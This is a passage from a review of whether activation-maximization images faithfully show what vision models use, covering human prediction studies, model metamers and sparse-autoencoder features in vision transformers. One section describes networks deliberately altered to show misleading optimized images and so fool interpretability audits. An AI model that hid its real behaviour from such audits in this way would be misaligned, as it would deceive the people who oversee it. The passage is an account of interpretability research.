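| D'Orazio and colleagues | Coarse shapes come before detail, and the result stays close to similar photographs | A blurred starting photograph and other similar ones | Best FID among the unchanged CLIP models they compared |
| Görgün and colleagues | Inner activations have the same distribution as for photographs | 50 photographs of each class | High recognition scores on two large ViTs |

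VITAL produces the most recognizable images for class logits, but it also needs the most specific photographs. Direct Ascent Synthesis needs no photographs, so it better tests whether a ViT's own gradients can produce a recognizable object. Nobody seems to have compared it with MACO and the Fourier parametrization on the same ViT, with the same logits, augmentations and optimizer. This comparison could show whether combining images of many resolutions helps for any reason other than the spectrum it produces. It should include several of the CLIP models on which Direct Ascent Synthesis worked poorly, because if a model gives images with natural spectra that are still unreadable, studying it could help find another cause.

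## Whether a legible image shows what the model uses

People may recognize what an optimized image shows even when something else drives the unit on natural images. The constraints that make images legible also reduce the unit's response, as the crops and noise did in the MACO ablation. Researchers disagree about whether the lost part of the response matters.

### Two views of the noise

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues took the view that the noise is the correct answer, because if the search returns noise, noise is what excites the unit most. On this view, a constraint that removes the noise changes the question to an easier one and hides part of what the model responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, raised the related worry that people may be unable to perceive the features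 a network is actually sensitive to. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, argue that constraints based on natural images hide how unrecognizable the results would otherwise be to people.

On the other view, the noise is little evidence of how a model ordinarily behaves, because no photograph contains such patterns at that strength. Feather and colleagues also provide an argument for this view. Many different functions fit the same training data, so networks can agree on photographs and differ widely elsewhere. The researchers point out that models often behave much like people on natural images and sounds, but not on signals generated from the model itself.

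The first view concerns the unit's response to all possible images and the second its response to natural ones, so both could be right about the same unit. They conflict only over whether the patterns in the noise also drive the unit in photographs, where they are much weaker.

The optimized image can't settle this. Suppose the linear unit with one strong coordinate of weight 1 and 10,000 weak ones of weight 0.05 is shown photographs in which the strong coordinate is 1 or −1 and each weak one is 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs of the weak coordinates are independent, their contributions nearly cancel and account for only 0.25 percent of the variance in the unit's response. If the weak coordinates always share one sign, which is independent of the sign of the strong one, they account for 96 percent. The optimized image is the same in both cases because the weights are the same. Faint patterns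 that vary together in photographs would support the first view, and patterns that vary independently would support the second.

### Predicting a unit's response to photographs

If an optimized image is faithful, it should help people predict how the unit responds to new photographs. Borowski and colleagues tested this on channels of GoogLeNet, for which the 2017 recipe produces readable images. Participants saw two photographs, one that strongly excited the channel and one that did not, and guessed which excited it more. As a guide, they had either optimized images or other photographs that produced extreme responses.

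In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with optimized images and 92 percent with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs, and experts did no better than lay people. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65 percent for optimized images and 73 percent for photographs.

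This test favours photographs in one respect. The reference photographs come from the same extreme as the correct answer, so participants can match them by any feature they share, including features that merely accompany what the channel detects.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that depends more on understanding what causes a unit to activate. As in the later MACO study, participants compared two copies of a photograph, each with a different square covered, and picked the one that activated the unit more. In the 2021 task, one square was placed where it reduced a GoogLeNet channel's activation most, and the other where it reduced it least.

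Each of five groups had 50 participants recruited online. Those who saw optimized images were right about 67 percent of the time. Accuracy was 66 to 67 percent for the groups that saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The group that saw no reference images reached 60 percent. Optimized images therefore helped a little. Olah and colleagues had claimed that the main advantage of optimized images is that they separate causes from accompanying content, but they did this no better than photographs. The MACO study did not compare optimized images with natural examples.

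None of these experiments can rule out the first view of the noise. If a channel responds partly to patterns that people can't see, participants won't notice those patterns in the test photographs, whatever reference images they get. Their accuracy therefore measures how well the reference images convey the visible causes of a response.

### Larger models and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), from the same research group, repeated the original task with nine models. They sampled 84 units from each, and at least 63 people per model passed their quality checks. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images.

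With photographs as references, participants answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model. ConvNeXt and the ViT did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, and neither larger models nor larger datasets made units easier to interpret. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) similarly reports that larger ViTs and longer training reduce agreement with human perception of whole images, though it does not measure whether people can interpret individual units.

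Zimmermann and colleagues found that optimized images were less helpful than photographs for every model on which they tested both, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50. That model's optimized images were significantly more helpful than those of every other model except GoogLeNet, so the cleaner look of images from robust models comes with more information about their units. The program only accepted optimized images that excited the unit at least as much as the strongest photograph, so a weak search doesn't explain why photographs still did better.

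The comparison leaves out ViTs, whose units were illustrated to participants only with photographs, because the usual method gave incoherent images for them. The researchers also rejected the method of Ghiasi and colleagues, which they considered effectively a random search because it adds large amounts of noise to the image. When they reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again. "Random search" seems too strong, since the noise shrinks to zero over the steps and the gradient still guides the image. Without optimized images for ViTs, this large study cannot show whether such images help people predict how a ViT's inner units respond.

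The researchers then made the task harder in tests of ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50 by replacing the most activating test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which still activate the unit more than almost all others do. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell close to chance with optimized ones. This is also a problem for the second view. If the aim is to explain ordinary behaviour, the most activating photographs cover only a small part of it.

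### Networks altered to show misleading images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network can produce legible optimized images that have nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs. They altered GoogLeNet by adding a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced during activation maximization. Let $F$ be the response of a unit that detects feathers and $D$ that of a unit that detects donuts. The altered unit computes

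$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(D-kE\big),$$

where $k$ is a large constant. On a photograph, $E=1$ makes the second term zero, so the unit responds to feathers. The search starts from noise, where $E=0$ makes the first term zero, so gradient ascent produces a donut. An optimized image never looks enough like a photograph for the classifier to switch over.

The classifier was right 99.49 percent of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer in this way, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They could also make the search return an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa.

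A second method, which needs no classifier, adds filters that switch on only when the activation is higher than any photograph produces. With these filters added, all 512 channels in one layer of a ResNet-50 gave nearly identical optimized images, and accuracy did not change. The filters are an artificial example of what the second view describes, in which strong responses outside the range of photographs have no effect on ordinary behaviour.

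These networks had to be built deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary training produces the same problem. They matter most when a regulator uses activation maximization to audit a model that its developer wants to misrepresent.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Suppose we know only the images that give a unit's highest and lowest activations, together with those activations. For most kinds of function, including neural networks, no method of predicting the other activations can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint. Two linear units with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, show why:

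$$f_1(x)=0.9x_1+0.1x_2,\qquad f_2(x)=0.1x_1+0.9x_2.$$

Both units have their highest activation, 1, when both pixels are 1, and their lowest, 0, when both pixels are 0. But for the image $(1,0)$, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The maximum shows which pixels raise the response but not how much each one matters.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed for an arbitrary function, and a few natural examples would not determine such a function either. Trained networks may be much more regular than the worst case, so experiments are needed to find out how much an optimized image reveals about them in practice.

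### How a network processes optimized images

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. If an optimized image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same inner units as photographs of cats. They measured the rank correlation $\rho$ between the activations that two images produce in a layer, and rescaled it so that unrelated photographs score 0 and photographs of the same class score 1:

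$$s=\frac{\rho(\text{optimized, same class})-\rho(\text{different classes})}{\rho(\text{same class})-\rho(\text{different classes})}.$$

The score was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for an optimized image of a cat were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

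Even a faithful optimized image of an object wouldn't necessarily score 1, because it would leave out the backgrounds that photographs of one class also share. The missing backgrounds probably can't explain a score near zero in the middle layers, though, where units respond to textures and parts of objects. The result is important because GoogLeNet's images are among the most legible, and people can recognize a cat in one that the network processes quite differently from a photograph of a cat.

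The test covers only class logits and the 2017 method. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for new methods, but call it necessary but not sufficient. Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, would probably score well because it directly matches the inner activations of photographs, so a high score would be weak evidence that its images show what drives a unit.

### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

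The second view suggests that the noise appears because the search pushes a unit far beyond its normal activation. Feather and colleagues provide evidence that this is not necessary. They generated what they call model metamers, which are images that produce nearly the same activations as a photograph at one stage of a network. Let $A$ be the photograph's activations at that stage and $A'$ those of the new image. Starting from noise, gradient descent on the pixels minimizes

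$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

over 24,000 steps, with no smoothness penalty or other constraint. This resembles the image inversions of Ilyas and Engstrom, but Feather and colleagues did it at many stages and measured whether people could recognize the results.

The experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. In each experiment, about 20 people saw images for 0.3 seconds each and chose a category for each one. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. Those from the last stages often looked like noise, and people identified them at close to the chance rate of 6.25 percent. The network that produced them still classified them as accurately as it classified the photographs. The result held for all ten standard networks in the main experiments, including five trained on larger datasets, and for networks trained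 without labels.

A metamer's activations at the matched stage are about as strong as a photograph's, so an image can be unreadable without activating any unit there unusually strongly. This weakens the simplest version of the second view. However, the patterns in the metamer's pixels may be much stronger than in photographs, and its activations at earlier stages can differ from a photograph's. VITAL's images may be readable partly because VITAL matches several layers, since matching early layers leaves less freedom to change the image.

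Other networks generally did not recognize metamers generated from the late layers of a standard ResNet50. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the difference between networks and people is specific to each network. This is evidence against the idea that the noise consists mainly of non-robust features shared by separately trained networks. By contrast, the Fourier images that Fel and colleagues optimized for a ViT did partly transfer, perhaps because the optimization included augmentations.

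The metamers are harder to reconcile with the working classifier that Ilyas and colleagues trained on unrecognizable images. Perhaps a network trained on thousands of such images can learn a faint common pattern that an existing network does not detect in a single noisy image.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Late metamers from robust models were still less recognizable than photographs. A smoothness penalty also helped on a standard AlexNet, but less than adversarial training did. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation between resistance to attacks and metamer recognizability was 0.31, which was not significant, but a real relationship of that size could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

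A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet separates robustness from legibility more clearly. One version reduces aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a network shrinks an image without first removing frequencies too high for the smaller grid. The other begins with filters modelled on the visual cortex. Both resisted attacks about equally well, but the network with less aliasing had much more recognizable metamers at its intermediate stages and only slightly more recognizable ones at its final stages. The way a convolutional network shrinks images can therefore affect legibility for its inner units even when robustness stays the same.

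### Natural examples for vision transformers

Much current work on ViTs explains units with the photographs, or patches of photographs, that most activate them, instead of with optimized images. These units are often features, the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder, rather than single neurons.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) did this for about 6,600 features across the layers of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. Its authors and 16 people from outside the field rated features as more interpretable than neurons at every layer. Early features often seemed meaningless when people saw only whole photographs, but made sense once people saw the patch that activated the feature most. One detects L-shaped corners only when they line up with the patch grid. The ratings measure whether an explanation seemed clear, which is a weaker test than whether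 it predicts new responses.

Natural examples can also mislead. Attention moves information between patches, so the patch where a feature is most active may not be the one that causes the activity. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature in CLIP ViT-L/14 labeled "despair". It was most active on a patch of background floor, but the activity was caused by the combination of spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the photograph.

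To find what causes a feature to activate, Han and colleagues traced each activation back to the input patches. They then added patches to a blank image in order of traced importance, which restored the activation faster than adding the patches where the feature was most active. They also inspected 100 features per layer by hand. The location with the highest traced importance differed from the location of highest activation for about 14 percent of features at layer 22, and for far fewer in early layers. Mostly blank images are unusual, so the insertion results partly reflect how the model behaves on unnatural inputs.

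Optimized images can supplement these examples. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses MACO to visualize directions that represent concepts, partly to reduce the risk that researchers see only what they expect in a set of photographs.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change a feature and look at the result. If $h$ is a patch's vector, $z_k$ the activity of feature $k$ and $w_k$ its direction, they replace $h$ with

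$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,z_k w_k,$$

so that $\gamma=0$ removes the feature and $\gamma=2$ doubles it. A separate, pretrained decoder then turns the edited vectors back into an image.

They tested different kinds of evidence on 1,000 features for each model and dataset. For each feature, they gave the language model GPT-5.6-Terra pairs of new photographs that the vision model represented similarly but that activated the feature very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra then predicted which photograph in each pair activated the feature more. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for DINOv3, a recent successor to DINOv2. NABirds and CUB contain bird species, and Cars contains car models. Chance is 50 percent.

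| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Most activating photographs | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Most activating photographs and edited images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Most and least activating photographs | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All photographs and edited images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

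Adding photographs with low activations helped more than adding edited images. The edited images gave a further gain of one or two percentage points on birds and cars but slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Like the constraints on activation maximization, the decoder adds assumptions from outside the model. It might turn an invisible pattern into a visible change or leave the pattern out.

### What a sound test would need

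*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes that people should be able to understand an explanation, test it in controlled experiments and use it to change the model's behaviour precisely. For optimized images, this suggests two kinds of experiment.

A test would measure whether an optimized image helps people predict responses to new photographs. The photographs should cover the whole range of activations, because accuracy fell sharply in a 2023 test when the photographs had less extreme activations. Using pairs that look alike, as Gu and colleagues did, would make it harder for participants to succeed by matching backgrounds. Some participants should see natural examples instead, and others no reference images, to show whether optimized images help more than either.

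The other experiment would change photographs and measure the unit's activation directly. If an optimized image shows an eye, researchers could paste eyes into photographs that lack them and cover the eyes in photographs that have them. If the image is faithful, activation should rise in the first case and fall in the second. This test does not depend on what people can see, so researchers could also apply it to the noise from an unconstrained search, after reducing the noise to the strength those frequencies have in photographs. A phase-scrambled version of the noise would serve as a control.

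Only removing the noise patterns, not adding them, shows whether the unit relies on them in ordinary photographs. In the linear example, adding 0.01 to every weak coordinate raises the activation by 5, whether or not the weak patterns vary together in photographs. Setting all the weak coordinates to zero in a photograph changes the activation by 5 if the patterns vary together, but typically by only about 0.05 if they are independent.

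Fine detail is difficult to remove cleanly, because the blurred photograph is no longer a natural image and the unit may react to the blur itself. Swapping the fine detail of two photographs would keep its overall strength realistic, but the detail would no longer fit the shapes around it. Swaps between photographs of the same class could serve as a control, since they create the same mismatch but should preserve most of the class information.
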